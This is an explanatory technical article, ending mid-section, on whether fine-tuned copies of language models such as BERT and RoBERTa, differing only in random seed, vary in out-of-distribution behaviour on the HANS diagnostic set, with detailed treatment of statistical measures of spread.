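# Do larger and better-pretrained language models vary less across fine-tuning seeds out of distribution?

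## Fine-tuning seeds, diagnostic sets and how spread is measured

Fine-tuning-seed variation is the difference in behaviour between copies of one language model that were given the same further training (fine-tuning) on the same data but with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. The copies usually score almost alike on test data of the same kind as the training data (in-distribution), but may not on test data of a different kind (out-of-distribution). McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one hundred copies of BERT. The copies' in-distribution scores all fell within 1.2 percentage points of each other, but their scores on one simple kind of sentence pair ranged from 0% to 66%. The question is whether larger models and more pretraining reduce such differences or only raise the average score.

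How much models vary across fine-tuning seeds affects how far a test of one trained model applies to others trained the same way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, checks it for some unwanted behaviour and finds none, then retrains it with the same data and recipe but a new seed. The first check also covers the second model if every seed leads to the same learned rule, but it is weak evidence if the rule depends on the seed.

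A larger model can change either the mean accuracy across fine-tuning seeds or the spread without changing the other, so a higher mean does not show that accuracy varies less. A mean of 80%, for example, could come from fine-tuned copies that all score 80%, or from four copies in five that score 100% and one that scores 0%.

### What the seed controls

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict missing or following words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. Pretraining is expensive, so researchers nearly always start every fine-tuning run from the same stored weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The set-up determines which remaining sources of randomness the fine-tuning seed controls.

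Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa read a whole text, and to output a label they need a new final layer, the classifier head. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) used a version of BERT in which the head held 2,048 of some 340 million weights, or 0.0006%. The seed sets the head's random starting values, the order of the training examples and, where the recipe includes dropout, which parts of the network switch off at each step.

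Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for the head's starting values and the data order, and ran every combination, for 625 runs on each of three small tasks. On one of them, an entailment task called RTE, the standard deviation of in-distribution accuracy was 6.9 points over all runs. It averaged 6.6 points with the head's starting values fixed and 6.7 with the data order fixed, so varying either factor alone produced nearly all the spread. Five years later, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reported that the two factors also contributed roughly equally out of distribution, with extreme cases in which changing one of them moved accuracy by over 90%.

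Pattern-based fine-tuning doesn't add a new, randomly initialized classifier head. It phrases the task as a question and uses the model's existing word-prediction layer to predict "Yes" or "No". Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used this method for most of their runs in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*.

LoRA, a less resource-intensive method now common for large models, freezes the pretrained weights W* and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses the weights W = W* + (α/r)BA, where r is the small inner dimension and α is a constant. By default, A starts random and B starts at zero. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) shows that this makes the product zero, so training starts from the pretrained model whatever the seed. The random values in A can affect only the training that follows. The choice of which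 matrix starts random does affect results. Starting with a random B and a zero A also gives a product of zero, but Hayou and colleagues found that it performs worse on average.

Studies also differ in what the "seed" controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, the seed changed the starting weights and dropout but, because of a quirk in the code, not the data order, so all three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. The paper therefore treats its standard deviations as a lower bound. Mosbach and colleagues' ten runs per model size differ in a "data seed" that picks which training examples the model sees, from 2 to 128 of them. The spread across such runs combines the randomness of training with the effect of which examples were picked, and the spread alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

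Almost all of this research holds the pretraining seed fixed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and attributed 89.9% of the variance in how the fine-tuned models generalised to the pretraining seed. That share depends on which pretraining runs were compared, so it may not hold for other models. Still, the result suggests that variation across fine-tuning seeds is only part of the variation a developer would see if they repeated both pretraining and fine-tuning with new seeds.

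### MNLI, HANS and three shortcuts

Most of the encoder experiments train on MNLI, a dataset introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). It has about 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Paid workers were given a sentence (the premise) from sources such as fiction, government reports and telephone calls, and wrote three more sentences (the hypotheses): one that must be true given the premise (labelled entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that could be either (neutral). The ordinary "matched" test set comes from the same sources as the training data.

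A model can do well on such data without working out what the sentences mean. If all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, "entailment" is usually the right answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described three such shortcuts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* and counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
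|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

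Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so each count includes the counts below it. Even the 261 contrary pairs are weaker evidence against the overlap shortcut than they appear, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model could fit those 133 pairs by keeping the overlap shortcut and adding a second one about the word "not".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to find out which rule a model had learned. HANS is a diagnostic set, which is a test on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the examples and the wrong answer on the rest, which are the non-entailment half. HANS has only two labels, so predictions of "contradiction" and "neutral" both count as non-entailment. The BERT model they tested in 2019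 scored far below the chance level of 50% on the non-entailment half, and 0% where subject and object had changed places. Larger models have since done better; Mosbach and colleagues found good scores on the lexical-overlap part of HANS in 2023, even after fine-tuning on 16 examples.

A model that always follows the shortcut scores about 100% on the entailment half of HANS and about 0% on the non-entailment half, which makes 50% overall. Some studies report overall accuracy and others report only the non-entailment half, so their spreads are not directly comparable. If every seed scores near 100% on the entailment half, the standard deviation of overall accuracy is about half the standard deviation on the non-entailment half. A spread of 6 points in overall accuracy may therefore be the same result as a spread of 12 points on the non-entailment half.

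### Underspecification

The usual explanation for why identical training can lead to different rules is underspecification, a term D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest comparison is a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many equally valid solutions. Because the pipeline checks only in-distribution performance, it returns one of the equally good predictors more or less arbitrarily, and a detail as trivial as the seed can determine which.

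D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which a model fits the training data best by learning the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that fits those images as well as possible will use them. Two identically trained models should therefore share this defect, whereas under underspecification they can differ. D'Amour and colleagues use that variation to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

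When seeds disagree about the rule, the data and objective left it open. They may also have left it open when seeds agree, because something else, such as what the model learned in pretraining, can lead every run to the same rule. MNLI is a mixed case because it contains some pairs that count against each shortcut. If all seeds score low on HANS, it could be because the data and objective favour the shortcut, or because they leave the rule open and the model always picks the shortcut.

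### Measures of spread

The range, the highest score minus the lowest, is easy to read, but it grows with the number of seeds even if nothing else changes. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations with 3 seeds, 3.1 with 10 and 5.0 with 100. Ranges from studies with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable.

The standard deviation has no such built-in growth. For scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the usual formula is s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)). Some papers divide by n instead, which gives a value about 18% smaller with 3 seeds, 11% smaller with 5 and practically the same with 100. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) divides by n and labels a row of results "VAR", although its formula gives the standard deviation.

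Both measures use only total scores, and two copies can reach the same total by getting different examples right. Zhou, Savova and Wang give the example of two models that each score 60% but give the same answer on only 20% of the examples. With two possible labels, this is the most that two such models can disagree, because each gets right every example the other gets wrong. Item-level disagreement measures this difference as the share of examples that two seeds answer differently. Their "consistency" measure is the share that two seeds answer the same way, averaged over all pairs of seeds. Across five seeds of RoBERTa-large on QQP, a set of question pairs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points, while two seeds on average gave different answers to 4% of the examples.

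*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports the same gap in a LoRA-type experiment. Models differing only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions, although the total score typically changed by the equivalent of one to four test items. The difference between two seeds' accuracies can never be larger than the share of items on which their predictions differ.

If nearly every answer is "entailment", two seeds will agree most of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the average agreement between pairs of seeds and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as the sum of the squared shares of each label among all answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If seeds agree on 91% of examples and the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.50 and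 κ is 0.82. If 90% of all answers carry one label, the same 91% agreement gives a chance agreement of 0.82 and a κ of 0.50. When every seed gives the same label to every example, as seeds that always follow the shortcut would on the non-entailment half, the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

Total scores and single answers connect through a piece of algebra that Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, applied to BERT. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a seed answers example i correctly and 0 if not. Accuracy is the average of the Cᵢ over N examples, and its variance across seeds is

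Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first sum covers variation from examples flipping independently, and the second covers variation from examples flipping together. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation on the ordinary MNLI test was 0.24 points, compared with 0.18 if the examples had flipped independently. On HANS it was 1.51 points, compared with 0.10. Nearly all the instability on HANS therefore comes from examples that flip together, many of them from the same template.

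The covariance between examples has two possible interpretations. One is that HANS exaggerates instability, because a thousand near-copies of one sentence count as a thousand pieces of evidence. The other is that predictions on similar examples change together because the model has learned a different rule. Zhou and colleagues lean towards the first interpretation and recommend more varied test sets. For studying whether seeds learn different rules, the covariance is the evidence to look for, as long as the 30,000 examples are not treated as independent observations.

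### Floors, ceilings and normalised spread

The mean accuracy also limits the spread across seeds. If x is one seed's accuracy, between 0 and 1, and p is the mean of x across seeds, then x² ≤ x, so the mean of x² is at most p. The variance is the mean of x² minus p², so it is at most p − p², or p(1 − p), and the standard deviation is at most √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviation reaches that limit only if every seed scores exactly 0 or 1.

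The standard deviation can be at most 0.50 when the mean is 0.5, 0.22 when it is 0.05, and 0.10 when it is 0.01 or 0.99. When the mean is near 0 or 1, the spread has to be small, whatever effect the seeds have. In the hundred-copy BERT experiment of McCoy and colleagues, the standard deviation on the passive sentences in the non-entailment half was only 0.01 because nearly every copy failed on nearly every example, which made the mean 0.01 too.

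Normalised spread divides the standard deviation by √(p(1 − p)). Three invented models show why a comparison across sizes needs it:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest possible | Normalised spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Large | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

After normalising, the spread hardly changes with scale as the mean rises, although the raw figures suggest that scale first doubles the spread and then cuts it by 70%. Someone deploying the large model may still care more about the raw spread of 0.03, since it shows how much the score will move. The normalised figure is useful for checking whether the seeds have become more alike than the higher mean already forces them to be.

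The normalised spread magnifies rounding errors when the mean is near 0 or 1. For example, a published mean of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 is compatible with any normalised spread from about 0.04 to 0.21. With the n − 1 formula and very few seeds, the normalised spread can also exceed 1 (scores of 0, 0 and 1 give 1.22). It is unrelated to the normalisation in the 2020 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who multiplied standard deviations by the square root of the number of test examples to compare test sets of different sizes.

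### How little a few seeds reveal

A standard deviation s computed from a small number of seeds n is a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed with true standard deviation σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% confidence interval for σ. For two models with the same number of seeds, the last column below shows how many times larger one model's s must be than the other's before the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their true standard deviations excludes 1.

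| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Ratio needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.88s to 1.16s | 1.2 |

Work on large models often uses three seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three, and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is so expensive. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672 on a set of quiz questions for three seeds of one training stage. Their standard deviation is 1.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.5 to 6.5 points. The paper warns that its standard deviations are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. With three seeds per model, the standard deviations would have to differ by a factor of more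 than six to show, without other evidence, that the larger model is more stable.

The error bar that papers usually print next to a score measures how much the score depends on which items are in the test set, so it can't replace a measurement of spread across seeds. It leaves out the variation from fine-tuning again with a new seed, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the variation between its LoRA runs to be roughly twice as large as the error bar. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, adding training examples seemed to improve the system steadily at seed 42, and one of the steps was statistically significant by the usual item-based interval. But the averages over three new seeds were flat across all four training-set sizes.

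All the intervals in the table assume normally distributed scores, which is doubtful in the cases that matter here. If models learn one of two rules depending on the seed, their scores fall into two groups with little in between. Dodge and colleagues saw two-peaked distributions on two of their small tasks, where one peak consisted of runs that had failed to learn. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar split in Llama-2 with 40% of the training labels flipped, where training ended in a robust solution or a collapsed one depending on the seed.

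When seeds fall into two groups, a small sample can miss one group entirely, and the estimated spread and any multiple of it will then be close to zero. If one seed in five learns the second rule, a sample of three seeds will miss that rule 51% of the time, and a sample of ten will miss it 11% of the time. If only one seed in twenty learns it, ten seeds will miss it 60% of the time, and even a hundred will miss it about 0.6% of the time.

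## One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT-base

The hundred-copy experiment by McCoy and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in workshop proceedings in 2020, is the baseline for every later comparison between models. A hundred runs are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 15%, and few later studies use nearly as many.

All the runs started from the same BERT-base weights, a 12-layer encoder. McCoy and colleagues added a classifier head and trained the whole network on MNLI for three epochs, or passes through the training data. Only the head's random starting values and the order of the training examples differed between runs.

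### Which scores varied

On the 9,815 held-out examples in MNLI's matched development set, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples. All hundred copies got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong. The shared errors included sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, which McCoy and colleagues took as further evidence that the copies had learned the overlap shortcut.

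HANS has six categories, because each of its two halves covers the same three shortcuts. In the entailment half, no copy averaged below 93% on any category. In the non-entailment half, the copies' accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% on the subsequence examples, from 3% to 24% on the constituent examples and from 5% to 55% on the lexical-overlap examples. The standard deviations were 2, 4 and 12 points, respectively.

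Part of that difference comes from the means, which were 5%, 13% and 28%. After normalisation, the spreads are about 0.09, 0.12 and 0.27, so the lexical-overlap examples still varied two to three times as much as the others, down from three to six times.

Each category also averages over five sentence types, which can hide a type that varied a lot. The table gives five of the fifteen types in the non-entailment half.

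| Sentence type and shortcut | Example | Range | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Normalised spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap (lexical overlap) | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0–66% | 19% | 17 | 0.43 |
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4–76% | 41% | 18 | 0.37 |
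| Passive (lexical overlap) | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0–4% | 1% | 1 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Clause after a word like "unless" (constituent) | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 14–70% | 41% | 12 | 0.24 |
| Misleading clause boundary (subsequence) | "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" / "The actors presented the doctors" | 2–13% | 6% | 2 | 0.08 |

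Scores on the "unless" sentences varied about as widely as those on the lexical-overlap sentences, but the constituent category as a whole varied less because nearly every copy scored close to zero on other sentences in it. Several other types, like the passives, had means of 1% or less, so their small spreads are weak evidence that the copies learned the same rule. The sentences with a misleading clause boundary are better evidence of stability. With a mean of 6%, their standard deviation could have been as high as 24 points but was 2, so the copies made much the same mistake at a similar rate.

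In the entailment half, most scores were close to 100%, which left them little room to vary. Accuracy varied more on one sentence type, ranging from 72% to 92% on pairs such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" / "The secretaries saw the actors".

The published figures suggest that copies that did well on one kind of lexical-overlap sentence tended to do well on the others. The standard deviation of the average across the five types was 12 points. It would have been about 6 if the types had varied independently and 13 if they had been perfectly correlated, so the average correlation was roughly 0.8. Zhou and colleagues attributed most of the instability on HANS to correlated test examples, but near-copies of one template can't fully explain a correlation between sentences with different structures. It seems more likely that the copies differed in how much they relied on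 word overlap in general.

That difference was one of degree. The normalised spread was 0.27, whereas it would have been 1 if some copies had followed the shortcut on every example and the rest had never followed it. Even the best copy got only 55% of the lexical-overlap examples right.

### Many minima and weak biases

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the variation comes from the shape of the loss surface. The loss measures how badly a model fits the data, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce it. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the loss further. They proposed that the surface has many local minima that fine-tuning BERT is equally likely to reach, so the head's starting values and the data order decide which one a run ends in.

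On this view, one remedy is a stronger inductive bias, meaning a learner's tendency to prefer one rule over another when the data fit both. McCoy and colleagues argued that people seem to have such a bias, since they arrive at similar grammars after hearing very different sentences as children. They also cited a 2018 experiment by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, who trained a hundred copies of each of six network types on artificial data that fitted two rules. Some network types learned the same rule in every run and others split between the two, so a network's design can determine which rule it learns. McCoy and colleagues also proposed training on more kinds of sentences, which would leave fewer minima at which the model ignores any one kind.

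The experiment tested neither remedy, because all hundred copies shared one architecture and one training set. A stronger bias could also favor the wrong rule. If every copy relied heavily enough on the overlap shortcut, the spread would vanish and the mean would be near zero.

Pretraining might supply the missing bias. It determines where fine-tuning starts and which features of a sentence the model already represents, though it doesn't change the architecture. A model that already tracks who did what to whom might need only a few examples to learn that word order matters. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared models with different sizes and amounts of pretraining data. It found that pretraining improved accuracy on diagnostic sets, though not consistently across them, and traced the gains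 to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. In MNLI, the counterexamples to the overlap shortcut are the 261 pairs counted in 2019. The study's results are evidence that pretraining can raise mean accuracy, but they leave open whether it also reduces variation across seeds. Testing that requires fine-tuning a better-pretrained model, such as RoBERTa, with many seeds.

Longer fine-tuning might have reduced the spread among the hundred copies, which were trained for three epochs. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and found that accuracy on the diagnostic sets kept rising well after the three or four epochs that usually suffice in-distribution. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, trained a BERT-base for five epochs and got 86.7% on subject-object swap, while the best of the hundred copies reached 66%. Its MNLI accuracy was an ordinary 83.3%. They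 used a different version of BERT-base, one that distinguishes capital letters, so training length may not be the only cause. Still, the hundred copies may have been only partway through learning about word order when training stopped, in which case some of the spread would reflect how early each copy started to improve.

### Straight lines between the copies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) later examined the loss surface between the same hundred copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They used linear mode connectivity, which tests whether two trained networks lie in the same low-loss region.

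The weights of a copy form one long list of numbers, so each copy is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. Call two such points θ_A and θ_B. Every point on the straight line between them is a blend of the two copies,

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. Each blend is itself a working network, and Juneja and colleagues measured its loss on 512 examples from MNLI, moving α in steps of 0.1. If the loss along the line never rises above the loss at the ends, the copies are linearly connected. If it does rise, there is a barrier, whose height is the largest value of

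L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

the loss of the blend minus the same blend of the two losses.

Barrier height can miss a hump in the middle of a line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.50. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier height is zero, even though the loss rises by 0.18 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, the greatest barrier height on any part of the line, which is 0.18 in this example.

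Juneja and colleagues first compared the five best and five worst copies on the lexical-overlap examples of HANS. The best copies were linearly connected to each other, as were the worst, but loss barriers separated the best from the worst. They then grouped all hundred copies by convexity gap and found two regions. The 12 copies in the smaller region had a mean accuracy of 9.6% on the lexical-overlap examples, compared with 30.1% in the larger region. The grouping used only MNLI data. The sharpness of the loss around each copy, which some researchers associate with poor generalisation, predicted HANS accuracy much less well.

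The copies in the larger region also used a shortcut. They tended to do worse than the others on the constituent examples, so Juneja and colleagues described them as relying on grammatical phrases, and the copies in the smaller region as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words. Which region generalises better therefore depends on the diagnostic set.

The difference between the two regions accounts for only about 29% of the variance on the lexical-overlap examples, calculated from the regions' means and standard deviations. The other 71% comes from variation within the regions, where the standard deviation was 11.0 points in the larger and 3.3 in the smaller. If the 12 outlying copies had also landed in the larger region, the mean would be somewhat better, but the overall standard deviation would fall only from about 12 points to 11.

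A change to the training recipe supports the same conclusion. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the barriers shrank and the distinct groups disappeared, but the distribution of scores on the lexical-overlap examples shifted only slightly.

These results support the conjecture of McCoy and colleagues with two corrections. First, Juneja and colleagues could join a copy in one region to a copy in the other by a curved path along which the in-distribution loss stayed almost constant, so the regions are not isolated valleys. Second, mean accuracy on MNLI was 84.4% in the larger region and 83.9% in the smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each, so accuracy on the ordinary test weakly indicated which region a copy was in.

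Juneja and colleagues also asked whether the shortcut-using copies just needed more training. They followed a hundred copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on QQP, the set of question pairs, and again found two regions. As training went on, copies near the border drifted towards the larger region, while those deep inside the smaller one moved further in. Differences in training progress therefore can't explain all the differences between copies, at least within the three epochs of those runs. But copies in the two QQP regions behaved similarly, averaging 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on a diagnostic set of reordered questions. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one copy in 48 fell outside the main region, and it generalised best.

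### Differences inside the network

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared the copies' internal representations, the numbers that each layer computes for a given text. They took the copy with the best lexical-overlap score and measured how far the other copies' representations were from its own on ordinary MNLI sentences. The further away a copy was, the more its HANS score tended to differ from that of the best copy. Averaged over the 12 layers, the rank correlation was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the measure of distance.

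Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layer at which the copies begin to differ. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the lexical-overlap examples and stitched them together in pairs, running each sentence through the early layers of one copy and the remaining layers of another. If the two copies represent sentences the same way at the join, the hybrid should still do well on MNLI. Joins in the early layers barely reduced accuracy for any pair. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first copy, hybrids of a good copy and a bad one lost a significant amount of accuracy, while hybrids within either group lost almost none. A direct statistical comparison of the representations also separated the groups in the late layers.

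Brown and colleagues concluded that the copies form similar features in their early layers and diverge only in their final layers, where some rely on the shortcut and others on syntax. They compared only the copies at the extremes, so the late split may look sharper than it is across all hundred.

Both studies detected out-of-distribution differences from in-distribution text, which would help a developer who has no diagnostic set. The method works less well when pretraining varies too. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned ten differently pretrained copies of a smaller BERT with ten seeds each, and the best rank correlations fell to 0.24 on a test with antonyms and 0.12 on one with numbers. A newer measure in *From Layers to Networks* (2026) raised them to 0.41 and 0.20.

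Work by Bhaskar and colleagues suggests why the hundred copies differed by degrees. They removed attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from a single fine-tuned BERT until half of its parts were gone, and repeated this with 12 random seeds. The resulting subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on one type of constituent sentence ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Nine heads survived in every subnetwork, including the subnetworks that followed the shortcuts completely, and several of the nine attended to words that occur in both sentences. Removing three of the nine from the full model cut its accuracy on subject-object swap from 86.7% to 3.6%.

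The model had therefore built its better rule on top of the shortcut. If copies fine-tuned with different seeds acquire different amounts of this extra machinery, their scores should spread over a continuous range, as those of the hundred copies did. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this explanation across fine-tuning seeds, and they cautioned that models with 7 billion or more weights may learn to generalise differently.

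## BERT-base against RoBERTa: more pretraining

RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, has almost the same design as BERT but much more pretraining, so comparing the two is a first test of whether more pretraining reduces the spread across seeds. In a master's thesis, *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) fine-tuned 30 copies of RoBERTa-base on MNLI and compared them with the 100 BERT-base copies of McCoy and colleagues. From BERT to RoBERTa, mean accuracy on the subject-object swap sentences of HANS rose from 19% to 91%, and the standard deviation fell from 17 points to 6. On the passive sentences, the mean rose from 1% to 18%, and the standard deviation also rose, from 1 point to 10.

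### How the two sets of runs differed

Both models have 12 layers. Diender fine-tuned RoBERTa for three epochs and varied only the data order and the classifier head's starting values, as McCoy and colleagues had. For BERT, Diender used the published predictions of the original hundred copies rather than fine-tuning new ones.

RoBERTa's pretraining differs from BERT's in more than quantity. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, while RoBERTa learned from about 30 billion words that also included news and web pages. BERT's pretraining fixed the choice of hidden words in advance, but RoBERTa's hid different words each time a text came up. RoBERTa's pretraining also dropped one of BERT's two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another. In addition, RoBERTa distinguishes capital letters and this version of BERT does not. Any of these differences could have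 affected how the model generalises.

The fine-tuning may not match either. McCoy and colleagues used Google's original BERT code, while Diender wrote a new script. Diender says the training parameters followed theirs but doesn't list the learning rate or batch size. The RoBERTa runs also used more than one type of GPU, and Diender warns that this may have added variation unrelated to the seed. Such variation could explain a larger spread in RoBERTa but not a smaller one.

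Thirty runs give a fairly good estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value lies between 0.80 and 1.34 times the measured one, and the two models' standard deviations need to differ by a factor of about 1.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The ranges are not directly comparable because one comes from a hundred runs and the other from thirty.

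### Mean and spread by sentence type

The table shows nine of the fifteen sentence types in the non-entailment half. Each cell gives the mean, the standard deviation in points and the normalised spread.

| Sentence type | Example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 19%, 17, 0.43 | 91%, 6, 0.21 |
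| Prepositional phrase, reordered | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 41%, 18, 0.37 | 83%, 5, 0.13 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 1%, 1, about 0.10 | 18%, 10, 0.26 |
| Adverb of doubt | "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | 6%, 4, 0.17 | 17%, 10, 0.27 |
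| Relative clause after the subject | "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" / "The senator saw the actor" | 7%, 4, 0.16 | 46%, 9, 0.18 |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | "The managers near the scientist shouted" / "The scientist shouted" | 12%, 7, 0.22 | 50%, 7, 0.14 |
| Clause after a word like "unless" | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 41%, 12, 0.24 | 60%, 10, 0.20 |
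| Misleading clause boundary | "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" / "The actors presented the doctors" | 6%, 2, 0.08 | 10%, 3, 0.10 |
| Apparent object | "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" | 2%, 1, about 0.07 | 1%, 1, about 0.10 |

On subject-object swap, the standard deviation fell from 17 points for BERT to 6 for RoBERTa, and the ceiling explains only part of this fall. The standard deviation can be at most 39 points at BERT's mean of 19%, and at most 29 points at RoBERTa's mean of 91%. If the RoBERTa copies had kept BERT's normalised spread of 0.43, their standard deviation would have been about 12 points. The higher mean therefore accounts for roughly the drop from 17 to 12, and the rest of the drop means that the RoBERTa copies were more alike than the BERT copies.

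Even so, one RoBERTa copy was a clear outlier. The RoBERTa copies ranged from 67% to 99% on these sentences, and the lowest was 24 points below the mean. It alone contributes about half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be about 4 points. That copy still scored slightly higher than the best BERT copy, which got 66%. A developer who fine-tuned RoBERTa once would probably get a model that scores around 90%, with a small chance of getting one that fails on a third of the sentences.

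On the passives, by contrast, the normalised spread rose from about 0.10 for BERT to 0.26 for RoBERTa. Rounding in the published figures can't account for the rise, since it allows at most 0.21 for BERT and at least 0.24 for RoBERTa. The BERT copies all scored near the bottom of the scale, while the RoBERTa copies scored anywhere from 1% to 41%. The sentences with adverbs of doubt show the same pattern, with RoBERTa scores between 4% and 37%. In both cases, more pretraining raised the average score only partway up the scale, and how high a particular copy scored depended on its seed.

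Normalisation also changes how some other rows should be read. For relative clauses after the subject, the standard deviation more than doubled, but the normalised spread was about the same, so the extra variation is expected when the mean rises from 7% to 46%. For prepositional phrases after the subject, the standard deviation stayed at 7 points while the mean rose to 50%, where scores have the most room to vary, so after normalisation the copies were more alike.

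RoBERTa hardly improved on BERT for a few types of example. Both models accept almost every sentence with an apparent object, and RoBERTa did marginally worse on these. Neither model did any better on pairs such as "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" / "The doctors resigned". The seeds agree on these pairs because they all make the same mistake. No RoBERTa copy scored above 1%, even though the average copy got 60% on the matching examples about the clause that follows "unless".

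The standard deviation fell in six of the fifteen types, rose in six and stayed the same in three. The average fell from 7.0 points to 5.8. Most of that reduction comes from four of the five lexical-overlap types, where the standard deviation fell from between 14 and 18 points with BERT to between 5 and 8 with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's mean accuracy was at least 89% on every type in the entailment half, so the reduction did not come from answering "non-entailment" more often in general.

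### Agreement on single examples

Scores on the ordinary MNLI test barely varied for either model, with means of 84% for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. But the RoBERTa copies agreed with each other less on individual examples than the BERT copies did. Diender found that two copies of BERT shared about two-thirds of the errors that at least one of them made, while two copies of RoBERTa shared about half. Fleiss' kappa was 0.76 for BERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa.

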